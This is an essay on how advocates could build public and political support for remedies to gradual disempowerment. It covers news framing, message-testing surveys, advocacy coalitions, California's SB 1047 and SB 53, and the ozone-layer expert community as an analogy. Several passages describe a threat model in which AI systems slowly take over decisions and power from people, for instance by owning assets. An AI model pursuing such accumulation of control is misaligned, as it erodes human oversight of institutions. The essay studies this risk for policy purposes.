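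The story is set in an ordinary competitive market, and its plot is one of decline. The workers are clearly the victims. The villain is harder to identify, because the person who fires the workers is sympathetic, the customers only want a bargain, and the competitor that triggers the layoffs does what any other competitor would have done. Competition takes the villain's role, but nobody can sue it or vote it out of office. CBS News puts the blame on "normal free-market incentives".

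The report also covers war, where armies that rely on human decisions would be slower than enemies that do not, and government, where Jan Kulveit repeats his paper's comparison with oil states. These examples widen the threat but rest on the same kind of pressure. Jay Chooi, who runs a company that tracks robot capabilities, told CBS News that AI could take over "just by continuing to do what it's supposed to do". In Stone's terms this comes close to a mechanical cause, except that the designers intended the automation but not the loss of power.

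The remedies offered alongside the hammer story fit poorly with the problem it describes. The first step CBS News suggests is measuring how much work people hand to AI, and of what kind. Margaret Mitchell, a researcher at the AI company Hugging Face, adds that measurement must lead to action. She wants AI developers and the companies that use their products to introduce "strategic friction", which means keeping people involved at set points in a process. But they might not, because a company that adds friction on its own, like Hammer Co., would become slower than its rival, and in the story that was supposed to ruin it. Friction would be much safer for Hammer Co. if a law required it of every hammer maker.

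Heroes are also scarce. Chooi said that gradual disempowerment needs "a whole-of-society approach", which gives no particular official a reason to start. If, for example, a legislator had proposed a common rule and a trade association were lobbying against it, a reporter could include both in the story, giving readers someone to support and someone to oppose.

### What a message test can show

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) argues that campaigners should lead with harms close to people's lives, not with human extinction. Two of its four authors work at the Seismic Foundation, a non-profit that wants more public pressure for responsible AI, and another works at the campaign agency Blue State.

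The researchers surveyed 1,063 Americans online on 20 and 21 October 2025. They wrote 18 short messages of similar length, three for each of six themes. Each respondent answered 15 questions. Each question showed four randomly chosen messages and asked which would make the respondent most likely, and which least likely, to do something such as sign a petition or contact a representative. Each person saw each message about three times, and the whole sample saw each one roughly 3,500 times. This method, maximum difference scaling, forces people to choose, whereas ordinary rating scales let them call everything important. The researchers weighted the answers to match the population by gender, age, region, education and 2024 vote.

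Messages about jobs scored highest, followed by those about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, while those about inequality, mental health and existential risk did worse. Existential risk had the lowest score overall and came last or second to last in most demographic groups, though 18 to 24-year-olds ranked it fourth. The three messages about children scored more consistently than those on any other theme, so the exact wording seemed to matter less. One message about an AI therapist lowered the mental health average. Without it, people chose the theme's messages as best and worst about equally often.

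Trippenbach and colleagues explain the poor result for extinction with three ideas from psychology: people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and engage less with things outside their own experience. They acknowledge that they did not test these explanations for AI, but their ranking does not depend on the explanations being right.

However, the ranking shows only that people preferred a message about jobs to one about extinction, not that either would get many of them to write to a representative. People also often fail to do what they tell a survey they would do. None of the six themes was about losing influence over government or the economy, so the test did not measure how a direct message about gradual disempowerment would perform. A high score is unlikely because the harm is diffuse and long-term, though the jobs theme covers part of it.

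Focus group participants cared a great deal about jobs, the winning theme, but they rarely connected the danger to politics and often thought it was up to them to retrain or protect their position. In Stone's terms, they told an inadvertent story in which the worker was the careless party. A campaign about jobs may therefore have to change people's view of the cause as well as raise their concern. Messages about children have an advantage because few people would blame a child for being careless.

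Some campaigners also argue that warnings of catastrophe are failing, citing the Seismic Foundation for a fall in concern about losing control of AI from 67 to 36 percent in two years. The evidence for this fall is weak. The survey behind Seismic's *On the Razor's Edge* (2025) took place in June 2025, so a two-year trend would need an earlier survey with a comparable question. The foundation's own announcement described concern about AI as close to becoming mainstream. Trippenbach and colleagues cite the same report to say that concern about loss of control is holding steady at around 60 percent.

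The way a survey counts answers could produce a gap that large. Verasight's *People worry about losing human oversight of AI* (2025) reports that 85 percent of 1,509 American adults were concerned about losing human oversight of AI that summer, with 58 percent very or extremely concerned and 27 percent only "somewhat" concerned. If one poll counted the "somewhat" answers and a later one didn't, concern could appear to collapse when nobody had changed their mind. The reported fall is not a sound reason to stop discussing loss of control.

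AI may no longer rank low among public worries. In Seismic's 2025 survey, it ranked below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. *AI becomes a top global concern*, from GZERO Media, reports that AI ranked above immigration, energy security and geopolitical rivalry in a later Public First poll of rich and emerging economies. Respondents feared losing their jobs and losing control of advanced systems. The two surveys covered different countries, so they do not measure a change, but they make it harder to assume that the public cares only about nearby harms.

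### Does Congress follow the public?

Public concern helps only if officials respond to it. Schiff (2024), in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, tested whether the US Congress did so between 2017 and 2019. He collected 4.9 million public tweets with the hashtag #AI, 1,477 tweets about AI from members of Congress, and 5,773 *New York Times* articles that mentioned AI. He used keywords to sort the tweets and articles into three frames: innovation (growth and industry), ethics (matters such as bias and safety), and competition (mainly about China).

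Two series can rise together without one influencing the other, for instance if both grow over time. Schiff therefore used a statistical model that accounts for each series' own momentum and compared the groups week by week. When public tweets about AI rose by one standard deviation, a typical large fluctuation, Congress posted about 1.5 more AI tweets that week, 22 percent above its usual 6.7. The effect of congressional tweets on public tweets was only about 2 percent. A second model, which included all three groups and allowed for delays of up to two weeks, gave similar results.

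The results by frame were less encouraging for campaigners.

| Frame | Rise in Congress's tweets when public tweets rise | Probability of a result this strong by chance |
|---|---|---|
| All AI tweets | 22.4% | 0.003 |
| Innovation | 20.2% | 0.015 |
| Ethics | 13.1% | 0.149 |
| Competition | 3.7% | 0.733 |

At the 0.05 significance level, the public led Congress on AI in general and on innovation, but not on ethics or competition. Schiff's innovation frame emphasised productivity, high-tech growth and training a larger AI workforce, so this result does not show that a message about jobs would work just because it is also economic. People who tweet that AI will boost the economy are not asking for limits on it, and if legislators listen mainly to them, public attention could encourage faster adoption.

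The ethics result also doesn't rule out a real effect. The estimate was more than half as large as the one for innovation, and Congress sent only about two ethics tweets a week, so an effect would have been hard to detect. Ethics grew from almost none of Congress's AI tweets to about half, but only from 5 or 6 percent to 8 percent of the public's. Legislators evidently became interested in ethics without much prompting from people tweeting about AI, possibly because experts and civil society groups reached them in other ways. That is mildly encouraging for researchers whose findings have no mass audience.

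Schiff warns against treating his results as proof of causation, since the same event could prompt both the public and Congress to tweet. People who use an AI hashtag also differ from the general public. His data end three years before ChatGPT, and legislators risk far less by tweeting than by voting. The study therefore supports the claim that public attention can help put AI on the agenda, but it does not show that attention leads to any particular law.

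### Do popular frames win the wrong remedies?

Trippenbach and colleagues think that concern about everyday harms can spill over into broader rules, much as separate worries about air quality, biodiversity and energy eventually came together as environmental policy. A public outcry over teenagers who died by suicide after long conversations with chatbots could lead to safety testing before release, independent audits, liability rules and protection for whistleblowers. Officials could later use the same institutions against greater dangers. Trippenbach and colleagues call the analogy a heuristic, and warn that campaigns could stop at shallow measures such as age limits for chatbots or provoke a backlash from industry.

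The concern about shallow measures has some support. California's 2025 law on companion chatbots, SB 243, requires operators to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts and to remind children every three hours to take a break. This may protect some children, but a company could comply while adults relied on its products for more and more of their decisions. Even the broader list would miss much of the structural problem. A test before release covers one system, but dependence comes from how thousands of organisations use many systems. Liability requires a claimant with a definite loss. Transparency rules could help more if they required firms to disclose which decisions they had handed to AI.

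Jobs are closer to the structural harm, because work is one of the main reasons that economies and states need people. Remedies for job loss can still go wrong. Retraining treats automation as an accident, and an income paid by the state could produce the dependence on government that Kulveit and colleagues warn about. But in November 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner introduced the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, which would require large companies and federal agencies to report layoffs caused by AI to the Labor Department. Popular worry about jobs could then lead to the collection of the kind of data that structural researchers want. The bill would not cover decisions that firms delegate to AI without dismissing anyone.

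Another objection is that a campaign needs a villain and may invent one. In *The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) compare one text from each of three camps to examine how competing accounts of AI risk narrow the choices governments consider. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns that superintelligent AI could wipe out humanity, wants a global "off switch". The investor Marc Andreessen treats regulation as an obstacle to prosperity. The Distributed AI Research Institute, which works on harms to marginalised communities, wants those communities to share in decisions and to be able to refuse harmful technology.

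Oldenburg and Papyshev argue that all three are deterministic, since each presents the future as fixed unless people adopt its preferred solution. They see similar assumptions in the EU's AI Act, which sorts systems into risk categories in advance, and in a 2023 US executive order, which used computing power as a trigger for oversight. They prefer continuous monitoring and rules that officials adjust as they learn. Neither risk categories nor computing power thresholds suit structural risk, because an office can come to depend on a small system classed as low-risk.

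Their evidence is limited. One text cannot represent a whole camp, and they acknowledge that they do not show how these stories reach policymakers. They also define determinism so broadly that it covers almost any warning, since warnings predict harm unless somebody acts. It even covers the third camp, which explicitly defends people's ability to say no. Their point applies better to the hammer story, in which the boss must automate or go out of business. Readers who conclude that nobody could have done otherwise may classify the whole problem as an accident.

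Gradual disempowerment does not fit neatly into any of the three camps. Its stakes resemble those in the first, but it places the danger in ordinary institutions, as the third does, and it is driven by the market competition that Andreessen celebrates. This might help it appeal to several groups, but it also means that no camp has an obvious villain to blame. Blaming the superintelligence that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute warns about would be wrong, since the scenario does not need one. An AI company accused of plotting to disempower citizens would deny it, probably truthfully, and punishing that company would leave its rivals free to carry on.

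Even when no one intends a harm, campaigners can target deliberate acts, such as the lobbying against regulation that Kulveit and colleagues expect from companies. A campaign can hold a company responsible for opposing a reporting requirement, or a committee chair for refusing to hold a vote on one, without claiming that either wants people to lose influence. This works best when a specific proposal already exists, just as residents near a planned data centre can object to a particular building.

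On the present evidence, job losses are a better starting point than harms to children for messages about structural risk, even though messages about children may win laws more easily. The main reason is that job losses are closer to the structural problem, and Trippenbach and colleagues' ranking adds only a little support. A more useful experiment would pair a frame with a remedy, such as job losses with mandatory reporting or with retraining, and measure whether people still support the remedy after hearing what it would cost.

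## Which coalitions could take up structural AI risk?

Even when campaigners describe a slow harm well, somebody has to keep pressing for a remedy for years after the news has moved on. The political scientists Paul Sabatier and Hank Jenkins-Smith developed the advocacy coalition framework in the late 1980s to explain who does this and when they win. It treats policy as a long contest between alliances, each trying to turn its beliefs into law. No alliance has yet formed around structural AI risk. The people best placed to press for limits on dependence already belong to unions, child-safety campaigns, AI safety groups and other movements, and they would have to add this work to their original causes.

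### What holds a coalition together

*The advocacy coalition framework* (Weible and Nohrstedt, 2012) defines a coalition as people who share policy core beliefs and coordinate their behaviour to a non-trivial degree. Members may be legislators, officials, lobbyists, scientists or journalists. The framework sorts beliefs into three levels. Deep core beliefs are general values, such as how far the state should restrict private business, and they hardly ever change. Policy core beliefs apply to one policy area, for example whether the law should limit the decisions that organisations hand to AI. Secondary beliefs, which people give up first under pressure, concern details such as how large a company must be before it has to report its use of AI.

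Allies therefore don't need to share every value. A researcher who fears human extinction and a union organiser who fears layoffs could belong to the same coalition if both wanted the law to keep people in charge of important decisions and they worked together on it. Their cooperation could range from exchanging information to following a joint plan. *Coalitions, coordination, and contestation* (Wesche, Dütschke and colleagues, 2025) reviews 45 publications on how coalitions coordinate and stresses trust and access to resources as well as shared beliefs.

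A common enemy also makes allies more willing to cooperate. People remember losses more than gains, and in a bitter dispute they come to overestimate their opponents' power and malice, which the framework calls the "devil shift". The shift also makes compromise with opponents harder.

Coalitions draw on six resources: legal authority to make decisions, public opinion, information, supporters they can mobilise, money and skilled leadership. Legal authority matters most, because the coalition that dominates a subsystem usually has members or allies in decision-making offices. Sabatier and Jenkins-Smith expected the core of a policy to survive as long as the coalition that created it stayed in power, unless a higher level of government imposed a change.

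They originally thought that major change required a shock from outside the subsystem. In a 2007 revision, Sabatier and Weible allowed for four paths, none of which guarantees change:

- **Events outside the subsystem**, such as a recession or a change of government.
- **Events inside it**, such as a scandal or a policy failure, after which people are quicker to assign blame.
- **Learning**, when experience or evidence changes what coalition members believe.
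- **Negotiated agreement**, which is most likely when both sides find the present situation unacceptable and have nowhere else to take their case.

For dependence on AI, negotiation looks the least promising of these, because the companies that gain from wider use of AI have little reason to find the present situation unacceptable. Learning between opponents is also difficult. Under the framework, this should be easier where people have agreed quantitative measures and accepted theory, and where the problem concerns natural systems, which do not act strategically. Reliance on AI is a social problem without an agreed measure. Rivals should also learn most from each other when conflict is moderate and when a prestigious forum run on professional norms brings their experts together. Advocates could at least try to create such a forum.

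### Which paths researchers have found

*There and Back Again* (Pierce, Peterson and colleagues, 2017) catalogued 161 applications of the framework published between 2007 and 2014, by first authors from 25 countries. A companion review, *Policy Change* (2017), covers the 67 articles that dealt with policy change, which examined 148 policy processes. The table uses counts from Knowt's study notes on this review, also titled *Policy Change*. Of the 148 processes, 131 ended in a change of policy.

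| Path | Policy changes in which researchers found it | As the only path |
|---|---|---|
| Events outside the subsystem | 78 (60%) | 20 |
| Learning | 73 (56%) | 16 |
| Negotiated agreement | 41 (31%) | 13 |
| Imposed by a higher government | 20 (15%) | 2 |
| Events inside the subsystem | 13 (10%) | 1 |

More than half of the policy changes involved several paths at once, most often an outside event together with learning. In 81 of the 131 cases, groups outside the dominant coalition had mobilised. This suggests that a recession blamed on automation would help advocates most if they were already organised and had evidence ready.

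The counts do not show how often an outside event leads to policy change. Only 17 of the 148 processes ended without a change, so researchers mostly studied policies that had changed and looked back for causes. They did not count the recessions and elections that led to no change. Only four of the changes concerned science and technology, compared with 54 in environment and energy. The coding was also imprecise. Pierce's conference version of the review, *Policy Change and the Advocacy Coalition Framework*, reported that coders agreed on at least 80 percent of their judgements, but that the lowest agreement was only moderate on a stricter measure that discounts agreement by chance.

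*The advocacy coalition framework* (2018), a critical chapter, describes the framework as largely an account of how people form beliefs and bring them into policy, and says its hypotheses are mostly trivial and seldom confirmed. In *The Antecedents and Evolution of Policy Change*, Fullerton, Heikkila and colleagues traced 76 changes to Colorado's oil and gas policy between 2007 and 2021. They found all four of the framework's paths to policy change, but also changes that grew out of earlier policies or efforts to calm a conflict. The framework is a safer guide to who might ally with whom than to when they will succeed.

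### Coalitions in AI policy so far

In a conference paper, Müller-Perron (2025) and a co-author applied the framework to the United States under President Biden, coding the beliefs, resources and strategies of two coalitions. "Innovation regulationists" took a libertarian view and wanted minimal rules, while "ethical regulationists" wanted stricter controls. The paper credits the first group with keeping regulation limited. That may be right, but the United States would probably have had few binding AI rules even if the coalitions had been evenly matched, because Congress passes few major laws on any subject. To separate the effect of lobbying from the general difficulty of passing laws, researchers would need cases in which the same coalition faced an institution that makes rules more easily.

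*AI regulation in the European Union* (Tallberg, Lundgren and Geith, 2024) analysed 505 submissions to the European Commission's 2020 consultation on AI. Every type of organisation expressed concern and supported some mandatory requirements. Businesses were less worried than non-governmental organisations, research institutes and unions, and wanted laxer rules. The gap was wider in countries with stronger commercial AI sectors, so a government with more to gain from AI would face more divided lobbying groups. The submissions record stated preferences but do not show who worked together.

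*What Survives Legalisation?* (Lake, 2026), a master's thesis at Leiden University, grouped submissions to the same consultation by belief. The groups cut across industry, civil society and public authorities. This is consistent with Tallberg and colleagues' findings, since businesses can be more relaxed on average while many individual firms agree with their critics. Lake then compared the beliefs with the EU's 2024 AI Act. Beliefs about oversight, regulatory design and administrative responsibility were more visible in the law than broad ethical or strategic claims. Lake suggests that EU lawmaking filters out ideas that officials cannot turn into enforceable duties.

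Lake's groups describe beliefs, and he does not claim that their members coordinated or influenced the law. Commission officials may also have preferred rules about oversight from the start, in which case the consultation had little effect on the outcome. Advocates can still take a practical warning from the result, because "people should keep their influence over culture" is much harder to write into a statute than "an employer must record who approved an automated dismissal."

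### Who fought over SB 1047

California's Senate Bill 1047 shows how an AI coalition formed and lost. State senator Scott Wiener introduced the bill in February 2024. *A Heated California Debate Offers Lessons for AI Safety Governance* (Kohler and Klaus, 2024) reports that it would have required developers of the most powerful models to publish and follow safety protocols, take reasonable care to avoid catastrophic harm, be able to shut their models down, and undergo yearly outside audits. Catastrophic harm included events such as attacks on infrastructure with mass casualties.

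The bill's sponsors were the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, the economic justice group Economic Security California Action, and the youth organisation Encode Justice. The AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported it, as did Elon Musk and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA. More than 100 current and former employees of AI companies signed a letter asking the governor to approve it. After amendments, Anthropic judged that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

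OpenAI, Google, Meta and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed the bill. So did well-known researchers, including Fei-Fei Li and Andrew Ng, and several Democratic members of Congress from California, including Nancy Pelosi. They argued that it relied on alarmist fantasies, would hurt the state's competitiveness and threatened open models, which anyone can download and adapt. They also said it did nothing about nearer problems such as discrimination and job losses. Supporters replied that the bill mostly wrote into law promises the companies had already made, and that other bills could deal with other risks.

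Over the summer Wiener gave up secondary points to save the core of the bill. He dropped criminal penalties for perjury and adopted the "reasonable care" standard, which courts already apply to negligence. The legislature passed the bill in August with support from both parties, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. He endorsed its aims but objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models and did not account for whether a system made critical decisions or handled sensitive data.

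The two sides' resources were more evenly matched than the result suggests. Both had famous scientists, so Governor Newsom could find expert backing for either choice. Supporters also had a legislative majority and a skilled sponsor, while opponents included firms that the state relies on for tax revenue and senior members of the governor's own party. Nobody outside his office can say how much each of these counted. Supporters clearly lacked the governor's approval, which they needed because an override takes two-thirds of both chambers and California's legislature had not overridden a veto in more than forty years.

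Newsom then asked a group of experts, including Li, to study how to regulate such models. In September 2025, after the group had reported, he signed a narrower Wiener bill, SB 53. It requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and it protects whistleblowers, but it omits the audits and the shutdown requirement. The sequence fits the framework well because a respected forum included a prominent opponent, the sponsor conceded more details, and the final law reflected the belief that developers owe the public some account of their safety work.

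Like the White House accord, SB 1047 would have done little about dependence on AI. Newsom's objection to the bill was in one respect closer to the structural problem, because it drew attention to how people use a system. But in 2025 he also vetoed SB 7, a bill about use that California's main union federation sponsored. It would have stopped employers from relying solely on automated systems to discipline or dismiss workers, and Newsom called its restrictions too broad. Advocates who move from regulating models to regulating their use may therefore swap one set of opponents for a larger one, because far more businesses use AI than build it.

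### Seven possible carriers

Few organisations have taken a position on remedies for structural risk, so the entries in the table are inferred from what each group has said or done about related issues. Individual organisations within a group will differ.

| Group | Core belief it would bring | Main resources | Remedy it could support | Remedy it would probably oppose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety groups | Advanced AI could escape human control, so governments must oversee it | Technical knowledge, philanthropic money, access to officials | Measuring how far AI makes major decisions, and limits on systems that act without supervision | AI delegates that represent people, until someone can verify them |
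| Critics of present-day AI harms | AI gives companies and governments unaccountable power over people | Documented cases, legal skill, links to affected communities | Impact assessments and a right to contest automated decisions | New powers for a few experts or companies to manage AI |
| Unions | Workers should have a say in automation and a share of its gains | Members, strikes, contracts | Reporting of AI layoffs, bargaining over AI, taxes on AI revenue | A state income offered in place of jobs |
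| Child-safety groups | Companies owe children special protection | Parents' testimony, support in both parties | Limits on chatbots that encourage emotional dependence | AI advisers or delegates that minors can use unsupervised |
| AI company employees, such as the signatories of "Pacing the Frontier" | People outside the companies cannot see the risks clearly enough | Inside knowledge, scarce skills | Disclosure of how far companies use AI to build AI, and whistleblower protection | Taxes that cut the value of their shares |
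| Civil-liberties conservatives | Neither the state nor large technology companies should monitor or steer citizens | Votes in Republican legislatures, conservative media, lawsuits | Human review of government decisions, and bans on AI owning property | AI taxes, a state income, a large federal database on AI use |
| AI companies and firms that use AI | Innovation benefits everyone, and rules should be light | Money, technical information, jobs | Voluntary reporting, or common rules that also bind competitors | AI taxes and mandatory limits on delegation |

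Unions have the clearest record of limiting reliance on AI. After a strike of nearly five months in 2023, the Writers Guild of America won a contract, without legislation, under which Hollywood studios cannot require writers to use AI or treat its output as a writer's work. But only about one American worker in ten belongs to a union, and a contract covers only the people who bargain for it. Unions also share part of their employers' interest in growth, so a union might accept much heavier use of AI in return for higher pay. Its members would be better off, but the problem Kulveit and colleagues describe would remain.

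Civil-liberties conservatives are less obvious allies, but some have already helped to enact a measure close to one of the structural remedies. Republican-controlled legislatures in Idaho (2022) and Utah (2024) passed laws that deny AI legal personhood. They grouped AI with animals and natural features such as rivers, so they were probably not concerned about gradual disempowerment. Still, denying AI legal personhood makes it hard for an AI system to own assets in its own name, which is one of the things Kulveit and colleagues want to prevent.

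AI company employees could supply information that no statistics office has. Their main limitation as advocates on structural risk is that they tend to focus on how companies develop models. "Pacing the Frontier" concerns the speed of development at the most advanced companies. Slower development would give schools, courts and employers more time to adapt, but organisations could go on handing decisions to the models they already have. Signing a statement also takes much less coordination than running a campaign together, and employees who depend on a company for their income and shares may not go further.

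Firms have different interests. Some, like the hammer maker in the CBS News story, might support a rule that also bound their rivals. Tallberg and colleagues found that businesses accepted some mandatory requirements, which makes such support conceivable. Companies that sell AI would lose revenue from a limit on its use, so they would probably lead the opposition, and they have the money to do so. Leading the Future, a network of political funds backed by investors and AI executives, claims to have raised $140 million, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*.

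The table's columns suggest that some remedies could unite more groups than others. AI taxes appeal strongly to unions but would put off conservatives, firms and perhaps many AI company employees. Human review of important decisions could attract unions, conservatives, safety groups and critics of present-day harms, for different reasons. Reporting requirements could attract most of the groups, as long as the government did not build a large database of individual records.

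### Broad alliances and their price

AI safety groups already disagree about whether to seek such allies. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First told Transformer that organised constituencies will shape whatever Congress passes, and that AI safety will be left out unless it joins them. A March 2026 protest in San Francisco against the AI race drew at most a couple of hundred people, and McCoy expects far larger crowds at protests about jobs, surveillance, children and data centres. But the commentator Anton Leicht thinks the safety community's best assets are its experts' credibility and the public's vague support for regulation, and that a populist movement could squander both and drop extinction risk from its demands.

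Leicht's objection is weaker for structural risk. If a broad movement set extinction aside to focus on jobs and surveillance, it would move towards the concerns that Kulveit and colleagues describe. The danger for structural advocates is that a campaign stops at shallow measures, as Trippenbach and colleagues warn. For instance, a county's ban on new data centres does not stop local employers from using AI that runs elsewhere.

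*Bridging the Gap* (Stix and Maas, 2021) offers a way to cooperate without settling such arguments. Stix and Maas borrow from constitutional law the idea of an incompletely theorised agreement, in which people agree on a practical measure and set aside their different reasons for it. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights is an example. They think this method suits urgent shared problems where the disagreement is unlikely to end soon, and they apply it to the split between researchers who focus on AI's present harms and those who focus on its long-term dangers.

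One of the four areas Stix and Maas suggest for cooperation comes close to structural risk. Researchers concerned with the present and those concerned with the long term could both support limits on opaque systems that steer what people see and do. The first group would want to protect privacy and autonomy, and the second would want to stop one generation from fixing its values on all later ones. Stix and Maas also warn about public quarrels among experts. In the early 2000s, a dispute among nanotechnologists became a caricature in the popular science press, and the field arguably missed a chance to involve politicians in developing the technology responsibly.

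AlgorithmWatch, a European organisation that investigates automated decision-making, is sceptical of such partnerships. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Müller and Spielkamp object to advocacy built around artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning hypothetical systems with general cognitive abilities. They say this advocacy treats AGI as inevitable, so governments ask how to control it and no longer ask whether they want it. They also say it assigns precise-looking probabilities to events that nobody has observed, and multiplies even a small chance of extinction by the vast number of people who might live in future, so that no present violation of rights can count for as much. They argue that genuine dialogue between the two camps is impossible while this reasoning dominates.

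Müller and Spielkamp are right that strictly ranking issues by expected lives saved leaves little room for compromise. In the advocacy coalition framework, though, this is a conflict over deep core beliefs, and a coalition needs only shared policy core beliefs and some coordination. Many people who worry about long-term risk also do not rank every issue this way. Müller and Spielkamp's stronger objection is that one camp has too much influence over the agenda, because of the field's closeness to Silicon Valley and the $336 million they say the funder Open Philanthropy has directed to AI safety research. A smaller organisation may reasonably fear that it would lend its credibility to a joint campaign while its partner chose the demands.

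The two camps may find it easier to cooperate on gradual disempowerment than on extinction by a superintelligent machine. Müller and Spielkamp describe a chain in which rights violations weaken democracy, governments lose the ability to coordinate, and societies can no longer deal with existential threats. They complain that advocates of long-term thinking neglect such chains because the chains are hard to model. Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis describes much the same process. Some of Müller and Spielkamp's criticism would still apply, since Kulveit and colleagues assume that AI will become able to replace most human work, and critics who see this claim as company marketing will not want to repeat it. A campaign against unaccountable automated decisions would not need that assumption.

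Broad alliances have won on AI policy before, at least when blocking a proposal. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ban on state AI laws, after child-safety groups, unions and conservative politicians had objected to it. But stopping a proposal is easier than passing one, and these opponents did not have to agree on an alternative.

A promising first measure would therefore be a narrow law requiring public agencies to publish a list of the decisions that AI makes or shapes, and to let anyone affected have the result reviewed by a named official who can reverse it. Safety groups could support it as a record of how much control people keep, critics of AI's present harms as a form of accountability, and conservatives as a check on the state. Public-sector unions would have a direct interest in the staff who carry out the reviews. Companies that sell to government might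 object to the cost, but private employers, who had the most to lose from SB 7, would have less reason to oppose it.

Stix and Maas note that agreements of this kind are brittle and work best as stopgaps, and this one would probably break if its supporters moved on to taxes or private employers. They also warn against agreeing only on a principle. Nearly every group in the table could sign a statement in favour of "meaningful human oversight", but an agency could satisfy it by having one official approve hundreds of automated decisions a day. Before announcing an agreement, the allies would have to settle how many cases one reviewer may handle.

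## Can researchers carry their findings into policy as an expert community?

Most researchers on structural AI risk have no members to mobilise and little money for campaigns, but governments sometimes follow experts for their knowledge alone. *Introduction* (1992), the political scientist Peter Haas's opening article for a journal issue on the subject, calls such experts an epistemic community and sets out when officials defer to them. Researchers on structural AI risk share some of what Haas thought such a community needs, but they still lack an agreed way to test their claims, which gives officials an easy reason to wait.

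### What makes experts a community

Members of an epistemic community are professionals with recognised expertise in an area and an authoritative claim to knowledge that policy needs. According to Haas, they may come from several disciplines, but they share:

1. principled beliefs, which give them a value-based reason to act
2. causal beliefs, drawn from studying what leads to a problem, which they use to link possible policies to likely results
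3. notions of validity, meaning criteria that they set among themselves for weighing and testing knowledge
4. a common policy enterprise, meaning practices that they direct at the problem, presumably because they think this will make people better off.

Economists as a whole are only a profession in Haas's scheme, because they share methods but not political commitments, but he thought a group such as the Keynesians could qualify as an epistemic community. He also expected members of an epistemic community to withdraw from a policy debate if the evidence undermined their causal beliefs. A trade association would be more likely to keep lobbying.

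Officials are most likely to ask such experts for help when they cannot tell what a policy would do, or even which outcome would serve their own interests. Out of habit, they often wait for a crisis before asking, but experts can also prompt them by publishing an alarming result that reaches the news. The experts' influence tends to last if they then take posts in ministries and international organisations.

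Scholars have cited the theory more often than they have tested it. Dunlop (2011), in *Epistemic Communities*, counted 638 works that cited Haas's article, but found that scholars seldom checked for the four shared beliefs and often used "epistemic community" for any group of expert advisers. Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, adds that most studies looked only at scientists.

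### How scientists helped to protect the ozone layer

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone layer that shields life from ultraviolet light. In a companion article, *Banning chlorofluorocarbons*, Haas argues that a network of atmospheric scientists and concerned officials then gathered the evidence, took it to governments and CFC manufacturers, and helped both write their policies.

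The expert network on ozone extended well into government. *The epistemic community for the protection of the ozone layer*, a chart based on Haas's account, lists university chemists alongside Robert Watson of NASA and Richard Benedick of the US State Department. In 1985 another member, Joseph Farman of the British Antarctic Survey, reported with two colleagues that the ozone over Antarctica was thinning dramatically each spring, a finding that came as a shock.

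In 1987, before scientists had established that CFCs caused the Antarctic ozone hole, governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required industrial countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. In Senate testimony, Benedick (2005) said that perhaps the treaty's most extraordinary feature was that governments accepted substantial short-term costs to prevent dangers that were still speculative. President Reagan endorsed the treaty, and the Senate ratified it unanimously. The treaty has since ended 99 percent of the world's production of ozone-depleting chemicals, according to *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* (2018).

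This is encouraging for people who worry about slow, invisible harms, although Benedick was describing a success of his own network. Other scholars doubt that the experts deserve so much credit. Grundmann (1998), in *The strange success of the Montreal Protocol*, rejects both usual explanations, the consensus of an epistemic community and one chemical company's pursuit of profit, and instead traces how events unfolded. Falkner (2005), in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, puts more weight on companies, because ozone depletion could be addressed with technology that they controlled.

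If Falkner is right, the ozone case is a poor guide to AI. A few chemical companies made most CFCs and could hope to sell the substitutes. An AI company could sell systems that leave the final decision to a person, but many customers buy AI to avoid paying for that person. Ozone scientists could also name the chemical to ban, whereas people who rely on AI too much may be using the same product as those who use it well.

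### How governments choose their experts

A common objection to the theory is that politicians pick the experts who agree with them. Haas acknowledged that leaders may seek advice only to justify a policy they already want, to spread the blame if it fails, or to defend a decision to wait. He also found that politics tends to settle the issue when experts split into rival camps.

Dunlop describes how expert groups in the EU and the United States interpreted the same evidence differently on growth hormones for cattle and a hormone that raises milk yields, and how governments used those groups to justify opposite policies. In South Africa, researchers found a "counter-epistemic community" with its own account of AIDS and its own remedies. President Thabo Mbeki's government listened to such dissenters and was slow to provide antiretroviral drugs.

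Structural AI risk is vulnerable to this kind of selection because it touches jobs, taxes and elections. Haas reports a study of post-war economic planning in which experts could agree only on matters far from political conflict. Researchers may therefore have more influence over how a government measures reliance on AI than over whether it taxes AI revenue.

### What researchers on structural risk agree about

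| Feature | Ozone scientists, by 1987 | Researchers on structural AI risk |
|---|---|---|
| Principled beliefs | Governments should protect people and nature from avoidable harm | People should keep collective control of their institutions |
| Causal beliefs | CFCs release chlorine, which destroys ozone | Many sensible decisions to rely on AI can add up to a loss of control |
| Tests of validity | Atmospheric measurements and chemical models | No agreed test |
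| Policy enterprise | Cut CFC production | Measure reliance and keep people in important decisions, with no agreed limit |

The values in the first row cause little dispute, and the causal belief has support beyond Kulveit and colleagues. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, a scientific assessment that Yoshua Bengio chairs with the backing of about 30 governments, treats systemic risks as a separate category from misuse and malfunctions. Under this category, it discusses effects on the labour market and on human autonomy, including signs that people who lean on AI tools may exercise their own critical thinking less. Structural concerns therefore appear in a mainstream document, but listing such harms is a long way from agreeing that they reinforce one another until people lose control. The report also makes no policy recommendations.

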